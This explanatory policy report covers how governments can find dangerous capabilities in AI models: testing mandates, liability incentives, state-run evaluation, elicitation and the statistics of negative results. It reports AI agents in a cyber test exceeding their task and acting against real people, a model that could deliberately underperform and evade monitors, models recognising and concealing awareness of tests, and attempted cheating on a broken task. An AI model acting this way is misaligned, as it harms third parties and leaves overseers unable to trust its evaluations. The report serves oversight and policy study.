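# Mandates, incentives and state-run testing: how governments can find dangerous capabilities in AI models

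## What governments are trying to find out, and the three ways of doing it

Dangerous-capability testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities that could materially help cause severe harm, for example in a cyberattack, in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or in escaping human control. The tests concern general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which write text and computer code, use software tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments want to know which models have these capabilities, preferably before millions of people can use the models, but developers, the companies that train the models and decide on their release, hold most of the evidence.

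### Why a model's abilities have to be discovered

Evaluators have to give an AI model tasks and watch what it does to find out what it can do, because no design document lists its abilities. As Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science that grew out of a 2023 summit, today's models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. During training, the developer's computers adjust billions or trillions of weights, the strengths of the model's internal connections, until the outputs fit a mathematical objective such as predicting the next word in a text. Skills such as chemistry or breaking into networks, if they appear, are by-products of getting better at that objective. Reading the weights afterwards helps little, because researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output.

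Forecasting does not solve this problem. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) calls it the "unexpected capabilities problem". Overall performance tends to improve smoothly as developers add computing power and data, but particular skills have improved quite suddenly. The paper's examples include modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Other researchers dispute how sudden such jumps are, and a test with a pass mark will make a gradual gain look like a leap. Either way, a smooth curve for overall performance does not show a government which skills the next model will bring. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most advanced models, reported a recent case in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI built Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately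 planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never broke through it, but the later GPT-6 Astra did so in every completed run.

A model's abilities also grow after release, sometimes without any change to the model itself. Customers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data. Users discovered that asking a model to reason step by step improves its answers. Software tools such as a search engine or a calculator extend what a model can do, and Anderljung and colleagues point out that better tools make the whole system more capable even when the model stays the same. A test result therefore describes a model together with the tools and techniques available at the time, and it becomes outdated as those improve.

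### The four main areas of concern

The evidence has changed fastest on cyberattacks. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities as dangerous as the ones they had in mind. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and announced that the model had reached "Critical", a threshold in the company's own safety policy for models that can find and exploit unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had tested Astra on 20 serious software vulnerabilities. According to Fortune (2026), the model also found and used two others that had been unknown until then.

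The worry about chemical and biological weapons is that a model could give a novice the help that once required an expert. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that several companies released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule this out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that models have since surpassed PhD-level experts on some benchmarks in this field. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, and a high score on one is not enough to show that a model could help a novice build a working weapon, so the results so far are better grounds for caution than for a confident estimate of the danger.

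Loss of control means that a system acts outside the limits its operators set and they cannot readily stop it. A mild version has already happened inside a government laboratory, the AI Security Institute (AISI). During a cyber test, AISI gave AI agents (models that plan and act through software tools) internet access to match what a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and spent weeks tightening its controls, as it describes in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

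The fourth area is automated AI research, in which models build and check other models. The Singapore Consensus reports that developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside the company, including in safety evaluations, so the people nominally in charge may struggle to verify the oversight. This creates a particular difficulty for governments, because the developer's safety test is then partly the work of a model.

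### Capability, willingness, safeguards and risk

People debating these results often confuse four things: what a model can do, what it tends to do, what stops people from misusing it, and how much harm is likely to follow.

A capability is what a model can do when someone tries hard to get its best performance. A capability test is an attempt to find that out, and testers use the term "elicitation" for drawing out a model's full ability. AISI disabled the models' cyber safeguards in Zero Energy to do this, and warned that the results do not reflect how the models perform in public use.

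Willingness, called "propensity" in the research literature, is what a model tends to do. It covers both the requests a model goes along with and what it does unasked, like the actions of AISI's agents. Willingness can differ greatly from ability, as OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber shows. This more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, made for vetted security professionals, responded to 95% of requests for advanced cybersecurity work in testing, against 1.5% for the ordinary Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Someone judging Sol by its answers would have learned very little about what a closely related model could do.

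Safeguards are the protections a developer puts between users and a capability, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, and limiting who gets access. A safeguard test checks whether these protections stop users from reaching a capability the model has. OpenAI tested Astra with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's restrictions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports a refusal rate of 91.5%, up from 59% for Sol. Astra still failed to refuse about one request in twelve, so monitoring would have to catch those.

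Trained refusals count as both willingness and safeguard, which complicates testing. Some defenders receive GPT-5.6 Sol without its system-level cyber guardrails. That version responded to 2% of the advanced requests, compared with 1.5% for the guarded version, so nearly all the refusals seem to come from the model itself. A tester who receives a copy with "safeguards off" needs to ask which safeguards were removed. If the trained refusals remain, the test will mostly measure those refusals rather than what the model can do.

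Risk is the likelihood and severity of actual harm. It depends on all of this, and also on who has the model, what they want, and how good the defences are. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that judging how likely a capability is to cause harm also requires assessing the system's propensity to use it. The Zero Energy network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra starting access, so the result is strong evidence of capability but weaker evidence about the danger to a well-guarded bank. The same skill can also reduce risk. OpenAI began disclosing the two unknown flaws to the software's maintainers, who can then repair them. But once a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, users can remove the safeguards fairly easily, so the risk depends mostly on the capability.

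OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the Astra launch distinguishes capability, resistance to jailbreaks and behaviour reasonably well. It rates Astra's cyber capability Critical and reports that the model resists jailbreaks much better than Sol. It also reports better behaviour, with roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. The company also found that Astra, under pressure to evade its monitors, could deliberately underperform in a test without being detected. A test can therefore produce a missed capability, a dangerous capability that the model has but the test fails to show. All these findings come from OpenAI, which sells the model.

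### Mandate, incentive and state-run testing

Developers often test their models at length, but the case for government involvement is that they may still test too little or keep the results to themselves. Bengio, Clare and colleagues write that a company that delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less careful rival, that much of the harm from a bad release would fall on third parties, and that legal liability for that harm remains unclear. Companies also keep much of what they learn proprietary. Governments have three broad strategies.

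The first way is a mandate, a legal duty on the developer to test its model or have it tested. The European Union's AI Act contains one for the most capable general-purpose models. A mandate gives the work to the company that knows the model best and has the computers to run it. But it is easier for a legislature to require a test than to ensure the test is good, and a developer that would rather not find dangerous capabilities can meet the requirement without looking very hard.

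An incentive lets the developer decide whether to test but changes the consequences of that decision. Liability does this by making a company pay for harm that a proper test would have revealed. A safe harbour shields a person from liability or prosecution if they meet stated conditions, which can include testing. With incentives, the government doesn't have to write a test protocol that will be out of date in a year. But incentives depend on the company believing that a harm would be traced back to it, and harms from AI systems are often hard to trace.

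In state-run testing, public employees examine the model themselves, either because the developer agrees to give them access or because the law requires it to. This gives the government its own evidence, but it has to build an unusual kind of agency. That agency needs more than a public body that only receives sensitive information about such models. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists what the receiving body needs: the security to protect the information, the technical skill to understand it, the authority to act on it, and independence.

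A government can use all three at once. A law could oblige developers to test, protect those who promptly disclose a bad result, and let a public institute repeat some of the tests. Developers would then have a reason to test honestly, because their tests might be repeated, and the institute could use their results to decide where to look. Even a plain duty to report can work partly as an incentive; Kolt and colleagues argue that it could deter companies from speeding up development at the expense of safety.

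### Five choices in every design

Whatever the strategy, someone has to settle five matters.

1. Which models does the rule cover? The law has to draw its line before anyone knows which models are dangerous, so Anderljung and colleagues define their target as models that *could* have dangerous capabilities. The usual stand-in is the amount of computation used in training, which is easy to count and only loosely tied to what a model can do.

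2. Who tests? The candidates are the developer, an independent organisation and the government. The developer has the knowledge and also the conflict of interest.

3. With what access? A tester may get the same chat window as the public, or a version without safeguards, or the weights. Time and computing power matter as well. Bengio, Clare and colleagues warn that finding nothing does not show that risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

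4. Who sees the result? Publication lets outsiders check a claim, but a detailed account of how to draw a weapons recipe out of a model is dangerous in itself. Kolt and colleagues propose that commercially sensitive details go to government alone, and that findings about risks also go to independent experts and to those developers who share their own.

5. What follows from it? The answer can range from nothing, through stronger safeguards, to a ban on release. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, want the thresholds set in advance where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. That seems right, since a company with a finished product and a launch date is poorly placed to decide how much danger is too much. OpenAI's handling of Astra had this form on a voluntary basis: the model reached a threshold the company had already written down,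 and the company delayed the release and strengthened its protections first.

President Joe Biden's order of 30 October 2023 shows what one government wanted to find out. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), in the Federal Register, included a reporting rule that resembled a testing mandate but was not one. It required companies to report to the federal government on "dual-use foundation models", meaning large, broadly trained models that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order named weapons of mass destruction, powerful cyberattacks and the evasion of human control, and it covered models even if their developers had added safeguards. Until the Commerce Department set technical conditions, the rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence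 data.

The companies did the testing and sent reports to the government, which had no right to examine the models. The reporting requirement attached no consequences to a bad result. The reports had to include the results of red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries to find what a system can be made to do. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, was to write guidance for such tests. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any red-teaming they had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. On that wording, a company that had done no red-teaming in these areas would have had no results to report. Biden also added a state-run element by directing the Energy Department to develop its own tools for evaluating nuclear, biological and chemical threats from AI.

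### From the pledges of 2023 to the return of testing

When Biden issued the order in 2023, governments relied mostly on voluntary commitments. Leading developers promised the White House that year to report their systems' capabilities and limitations, and some promised the British government early or priority access to their models. Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November and founded the institute now called AISI the same year. Biden's order added a legal requirement to submit safety tests. President Donald Trump revoked the order less than fifteen months later, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, calling the requirement overly burdensome, as CIO Dive recalled in June 2026. His administration changed course after Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, alarmed the White House. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order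 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models before release. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists the choice between voluntary and compulsory testing among the questions now before Congress. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at evaluating models and verifying what developers say about them.

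## How dangerous-capability tests are run and what they can show

Evaluators can't ask a model to break into a real bank or help build a real weapon, so they give it a safer task, usually called a "proxy task", that stands in for the harmful act. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the procedure into four steps: work out how the system could cause harm, design proxy tasks, try to get the model to do them, and, if it can, take some action such as holding back the release. Most of the difficulty lies in the procedure's unstated assumption that a model which fails the tasks is probably safe to release.

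### One test from start to finish

When a government wants to know whether a new model could carry out cyberattacks, its evaluators start by defining the threat: who attacks, with what skills and money, and what the model adds. A criminal of ordinary skill who asks the model for help at each step is a different threat from a model that breaks into networks by itself, so the evaluators need different tests for each.

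They then choose tasks, often capture-the-flag exercises. In these, a string of text called the "flag" is stored in a deliberately vulnerable computer system, and the model has to exploit a security flaw to reach it. AISI has a suite of these exercises, and *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses results from 71 of them.

A model alone only produces text, so evaluators connect it to software, called a scaffold, that runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. They also limit how much computing the model can use, measured in tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. In the capture-the-flag data, each model had up to 50 million tokens per attempt and five attempts at each exercise, for a total of up to 17.75 billion tokens per model across all exercises.

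To get the model's best performance, evaluators can reword the instructions, let the model summarise its earlier work when its memory fills up, let it try again after a wrong answer, run several copies together, or fine-tune it on similar problems. How far they should go depends on the threat. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer's safety policy that matches this effort to the resources that likely attackers would have, and calls for more detail about those resources.

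Elicitation can change a test's result a great deal. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, McFadyen and colleagues found that raising the token budget from the usual 1 million to 10 million increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software-engineering tasks, nearly doubling an already large budget added only 0.3 points. On the capture-the-flag exercises, all ten models were still improving when they reached the 50-million-token cap, so even that budget was too small to find their limit. AISI reports that models solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more, so an evaluator with a smaller budget would have recorded those tasks as failures. Newer models also reach higher scores at large budgets, so a test that keeps the same small budget will understate models' capabilities more each year.

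Scoring a capture-the-flag exercise is simple, because the model either submits the flag or doesn't. Written answers about chemistry need an expert or a second model to grade them, and graders make mistakes.

Finally, the evaluators compare the results with a threshold fixed in advance. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, applies two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Fixing a threshold in advance makes it harder to move afterwards, but both of these are descriptions in words, so someone still had to decide which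 test scores would amount to replacing a rare expert.

### What the main kinds of test cost and can prove

| Kind of test | Main cost | What a strong result shows | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Writing good questions; running them is cheap | The model knows the material | Whether anyone could act on the answers |
| Expert red-teaming | Scarce specialists' time | Someone skilled can get a particular harmful result | How often it works, and for whom |
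| Simulated environment | Building it, then computing | The model can carry out a chain of actions | How it would fare against real defences |
| Trial with human participants | Months of work, premises and many people | People do better with the model than without it | Newer models and more skilled users |

Question sets are the natural first check because evaluators can run the same set on every new model. In cybersecurity, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) treats them as measures of the breadth and depth of a model's knowledge, and relies on practical exploitation tasks for evidence that a model can create attacks. Questions from a fixed set can also appear in the training data, in which case the model may remember the answers. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for this kind of testing, therefore calls for evaluators to report where questions came from before anyone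 treats a score as evidence of a capability.

Expert red-teaming suits risks for which nobody has yet written a good question set. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI ran such campaigns. The company chose experts to match the risks it was worried about, decided which version of the model they would get, gave them instructions and a way to record what they found, and turned the findings into repeatable tests. The experts could write prompts by hand, generate them with another AI model, or write a few and have a model produce many variants. People working by hand are better able to notice problems no one was looking for. Testers of GPT-4o's speech feature, for instance, found that the model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Automated prompting tests far more cases but tends to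 stay close to the problems its designers had in mind.

A simulated environment is a computer system built so that a model can attack it without hurting anyone. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study published by the AI Security Institute (AISI), used two: a corporate network that took 32 steps to defeat and an industrial control system that took seven. Results for the seven models tested rose steadily each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget, and they saw no plateau. Such environments are closer to a real attack than separate exercises are, because the model has to sustain a long plan. Making them realistic can also make them dangerous. AISI has monitored its evaluations live since its agents used their internet access against real people.

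Practical tests also become less informative as models improve. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow cyber suite, even with a modest budget of 2.5 million tokens. The suite still showed that these models were very capable, but it could no longer measure the limits of their ability.

### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

None of the tests above involves a person trying to do something with the model's help, which is the main worry with biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of this kind, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people around Boston with little laboratory experience to two groups. Both groups could use the internet, and one group of 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind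 and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen requests.

The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours, on five tasks that model the work of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Participants attended 37 sessions on average, so the trial took more than 22,000 hours of paid time, not counting the researchers' work.

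The main measure was whether participants completed all three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding compared with 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks in a statistical model, their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

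So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core sequence. The trial is good evidence against an enormous average benefit from mid-2025 models, but weak evidence against a moderate one.

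The trial covered only part of what an attacker would have to do. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one project. Many also used the models poorly by an expert evaluator's standards. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded an image, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. A determined attacker might learn to use a model better than these volunteers did. Hong and colleagues advise against using the result as a worst-case estimate. A regulator in December 2026 has the further problem that the models tested are more than a year old.

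High scores on knowledge tests can exaggerate a danger, just as poor elicitation can hide one. Models were already outperforming experts on biology benchmarks when the trial began, but novices with those models finished no more often than novices without them.

### Why success proves more than failure

A model that reaches the flag once without cheating has shown that it can, however often it fails later. AISI uses an automated monitor to look for cheating in its tests, but warns that the monitor may miss some cases. In one case, a configuration error made the task impossible to solve, and the model persistently tried to cheat. Anyone reading only the scores could have mistaken a successful cheat for skill at the task, or an honest failure for a lack of skill.

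A model that fails a test may lack the ability, but it may also have run out of tokens, refused, misread an unclear instruction, been given a broken tool or deliberately underperformed. The score is zero in every case, so evaluators have to read the records of the runs to find the cause.

Even if every run works perfectly, chance leaves a gap. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* on each try, that the tries are independent, and that evaluators see 100 failures and no success. The chance of that happening is (1 − *p*)^100. To find the highest success rate compatible with this result at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

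(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

If the true success rate were above about 3%, evaluators would see 100 straight failures less than one time in twenty, so they can rule out those rates with reasonable confidence, but not a rate of 2%. For larger tests, dividing 3 by the number of tries gives the approximate highest rate they can't rule out. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 straight failures. After five failures, a common number of attempts per task, the true rate could still be as high as 45%.

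A 3% chance of success is more dangerous when the attacker can fail and try again. Someone who can try 100 times unnoticed, with a 3% chance each time, has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, while someone who would be arrested after the first failure has only a 3% chance.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent, but test runs often share flaws. A hundred runs with the same badly worded instruction are closer to one experiment than to a hundred. More runs narrow the estimate only for the elicitation used, and a better prompt or a larger budget might give the same model a far higher success rate. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, concludes that a claim made without stating the elicitation is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". It cites work by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in which elicitation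 mattered much more than the model version on some tasks.

### Models that notice the test

Many current models can tell, or at least suspect, that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) covers this and other changes that make models harder to oversee. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

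Other measurements give lower figures because they count something else. Anthropic used tools for inspecting a model's internal workings and had a judge score whether awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that the figure for Mythos 5.2 on this stricter measure was 43% of transcripts, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Models may also recognize a test without disclosing it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the policy institute IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Evaluators who search a model's written reasoning for signs that it has recognized a test will therefore miss many cases.

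A model that suspects a test may still behave the same way it would elsewhere, so these percentages don't measure how many test results are wrong. The size of any effect on behaviour is mostly unknown. cheema complains that Anthropic's documentation for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a regulator can't tell how much to discount a good result. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that awareness of evaluations may be more common, and hidden capabilities stronger, than the company believes.

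When a model recognises that it is being tested, tests of what it is willing to do lose the most value, because good behaviour in the test may not carry over to ordinary use. Capability tests lose value when a model might deliberately underperform, as OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra could do under certain conditions. A success still shows that the model has the ability, even if it recognised the test.

Bad behaviour also becomes harder to interpret, because the model may have believed that the situation was not real. After the incident in AISI's cyber tests, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of a simulation. They recommend that evaluators still count such behaviour as important evidence. This is sensible, because a model that readily convinces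 itself that a situation is fake could do the same outside a test.

### What a tester needs

A tester who lacks time, the right version of the model, information from the developer or knowledge of the subject will miss capabilities. Each of these gaps causes the tester to miss them in a different way.

Testers who have too little time fall back on tools they already have. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that outside testers of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had one week, while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. In three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat runs that went wrong. Some testers told reporters that they were getting far less time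 before releases, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). Developers face similar time pressure. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before wider internal use of Mythos Preview, but the most concerning behaviour appeared only later, during monitored use, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

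Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that if testers get more time before release, the developer may keep changing the model, so the version tested may differ from the one released. But testing only the final version can be too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can cause serious trouble inside the company long before release. Apollo tests models for a living and would benefit from the closer access it asks for, but its argument holds regardless.

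The version of the model matters because safeguards can conceal ability. A tester who gets only the public product will often meet refusals where an attacker with a jailbreak would get answers, and limits on the number of requests may prevent enough runs for a reliable estimate. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three depths of access:

- Black-box access lets the tester send inputs and read outputs. It can include a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.
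- Grey-box access adds some view of the model's internal signals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, and the ability to fine-tune it.
- White-box access adds a full view of the internal workings and freer ways to modify them.

One framework defines three access levels by combining the tester's access to the model with the amount of information the developer shares. They range from AL1 (black-box access and minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access and comprehensive information). At AL1, a tester can find obvious problems but can try only a tiny part of the possible inputs. Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting alone does not. Access to a model's internals also helps with testing models that can detect when they are being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that without this access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify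 claims about loss of control.

Removing more of a model's safeguards doesn't always make a test of its abilities more accurate. Ahmad and colleagues warn that a model that has had only its initial training, without the further training that makes it follow instructions, is harder to use and may not show all it can do. Testers want a version that keeps its skills but doesn't refuse requests, and usually only the developer can provide one.

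Information from the developer helps testers decide where to look and how to interpret what they find. If they don't know what hidden instructions the model received, they can mistake an instruction to avoid a topic for ignorance of it. If they knew that the training data included a great deal of virology, they would know to test virology harder, and if they had the company's own results, they could check theirs against them. Developers often give only a summary or an assurance. In one evaluation, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results, which is useful but much less informative than seeing those results.

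The last need, secret subject knowledge, gives governments an advantage. To write a task that stands in for a step in building a nuclear weapon, an evaluator must know which steps are hard, and to score the answer, they must know what a correct one looks like. States keep much of this knowledge classified. An outside tester without clearance may set a task built from public knowledge and fail to detect that a model can supply the secret part. They may also be alarmed by a confident, technical answer because they can't tell that it is wrong. Barnett and Thiergart see the same difficulty whenever evaluators have to anticipate well-resourced attackers, possibly states, since the evaluators would need to understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do.

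Deeper access carries risks for the developer. A tester could leak trade secrets or misuse a version without safeguards, and company staff have to supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with controlled interfaces, temporary accounts, on-site work and confidentiality agreements, all of which other industries use. That seems right for most tests, though the most dangerous versions need as much protection during a test as before it.

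### What a regulator accepts with a negative result

*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that current tests are generally "not yet sufficient to rule out" a harmful capability. A regulator that approves a model because tests did not find such a capability is therefore relying on several assumptions.

1. The evaluators thought of every threat that matters. A model can pass every test for known attacks and still offer a route to harm that nobody tested.

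2. The stand-in task is necessary for the real act. If a model can't do the task but could cause the same harm another way, failure on the task proves nothing. Evaluators often try to make a test demanding enough to be realistic, and a task that is harder than the real act makes false reassurance more likely.

3. The elicitation was at least as good as what an attacker would manage, including with techniques that people invent after the test.

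4. The model did its best, and the evaluators would have noticed if it had not.

5. The system in use still matches the one in the test, with the same tools, computing budget and training.

Barnett and Thiergart discuss the first three and the risk of deliberate underperformance, and they separate misuse by people from harm by a system acting on its own. For misuse, evaluators may be able to defend their assumptions because they can have more access than attackers do. They can use and fine-tune the unrestricted model, while the public gets a monitored service. This argument is much weaker once the weights are public. For a system acting on its own, there is no human attacker to outdo, so evaluators would have to find something close to the true limit of the system's ability. Barnett and Thiergart see no current way for evaluators to show that they have done so.

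Using today's tests to judge future models requires further assumptions. Developers look for "precursor" abilities, which are expected to appear before the dangerous ones. This works only if the precursors do appear first, and early enough for a test to catch them. Barnett and Thiergart find no method that can establish either condition for future models in general.

They propose making developers publish the assumptions behind a test, where publication is safe, and justify them to outside experts. If the experts found the justification inadequate for a high-risk system, development would have to stop. The two also think that many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well, so a strict version of the rule could go far beyond a reporting duty and halt much frontier development at once. Disclosure could be required without the automatic halt. A regulator that knows which threats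 were tested, how the model's capabilities were elicited, how many tries were made and which version was used can at least judge which dangers a negative result covers, and order another test when one of those conditions changes.

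## Whether liability gives developers a reason to test

A company that must pay for the harm its products cause will look for dangers whenever looking costs less than the harm it expects to avoid. This is the economic case for using liability to get AI models tested. It depends on five premises:

1. Knowing about a danger doesn't leave the developer worse off than not knowing.
2. People who suffer harm can trace it to the model and win in court.
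3. The developer can pay what it owes.
4. The test finds dangers often enough, and safeguards reduce the harm enough, to justify their cost.
5. The people running the company expect all this before anything has gone wrong.

### The argument in numbers

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of having a hidden dangerous capability, and a perfect test for it costs $2 million. If the model is dangerous, releasing it without safeguards causes $200 million in harm. Safeguards cost $30 million and reduce that harm to $20 million.

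If nobody tests, the expected harm is 10% of 200, or 20. Putting safeguards on every model would be worse, at 30 plus an expected 2 of remaining harm. A developer that tests pays 2 every time but buys safeguards only for the one model in ten that needs them:

2 + 0.1 × (30 + 20) = 7

Testing saves 13 on average, and a perfect test would be worth buying at any price below 15.

Real tests miss things. If the test finds only 60% of dangerous models and raises no false alarms, the other 40% go out unprotected and do the full harm:

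2 + 0.1 × (0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200) = 13

This is much better than 20, so the premise about test quality holds even for a fairly poor test. About 4% of the models that pass would still be dangerous.

Whether the developer buys the perfect test depends on which of these costs it has to bear. In the table, "cost to society" includes the developer's own spending. The limit of 40 applies to the damages a court could collect, and the developer's spending on tests and safeguards does not count toward it.

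| Developer's legal position | Its expected cost without a test | Its expected cost with a test | What it does | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays for all harm | 20 | 7 | Tests, and adds safeguards if needed | 7 |
| Can pay at most 40 in damages | 4 | 6 | Does not test | 20 |
| Pays only for dangers it knew about | 0 | 7 | Does not test | 20 |
| Pays nothing once it has tested | 20 | 2 | Tests, and adds no safeguards | 22 |

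Immunity in return for testing alone gives the worst result. The developer spends 2 to learn whether the model is dangerous and then has no financial reason to act on the answer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, warns against a similar bargain, "blanket immunity in exchange for certification against a standard". A statute can do better, but only if its protection also depends on what the developer does after the test.

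### When it pays not to know

Whether the premise about knowledge holds depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The economist Steven Shavell explains in *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that negligence is the dominant rule and that courts keep strict liability for especially dangerous activities.

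*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) examines how strict liability and negligence affect companies' search for dangers. According to a summary of its results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014), strict liability leads companies to gather the right amount of information and take the right amount of care, because they pay for harm whether or not they knew of the danger. Under negligence, the outcome depends on the details of the rule, particularly whether a court considers only the care the company took or also its decision to stay uninformed.

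In the example, if a court asks only whether the developer dealt with the dangers it knew about, a developer that doesn't test pays nothing for the harm. If the court asks whether a reasonable developer would have tested, a developer that skips the test faces an expected bill of 20. Testing and adding safeguards where needed satisfies the court and costs the developer 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 5, so the developer tests. The victims bear any harm that remains.

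A negligence rule can even encourage too much investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle attribute to Kaplow and Shavell the argument that a company gains more from information than society does, because it escapes all liability by meeting the standard of care. If a court holds the developer liable whenever a dangerous model lacked safeguards, whether or not the developer knew of the danger, a perfect test is worth up to 17 to the developer but only 15 to society.

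Courts have some grounds for asking whether a developer should have tested. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers would probably face a higher standard of care than ordinary users because they are experts, and that industry practice in red-teaming and outside audits is already setting a baseline. It also cites a common but disputed economic definition, under which a company is negligent if it declines a precaution that costs less than the expected harm. In the paper's example, testing and safeguards together have an expected cost of 5 and prevent an expected 18 of harm, so skipping them would be negligent. *Operationalising Extended Cognition* (2025), which examines what a corporation can be said to know, suggests that failing to do even minimal checks on an AI system could help show recklessness, the conscious disregard of a serious risk, so a developer that deliberately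 avoids testing can't count on ignorance as a defence.

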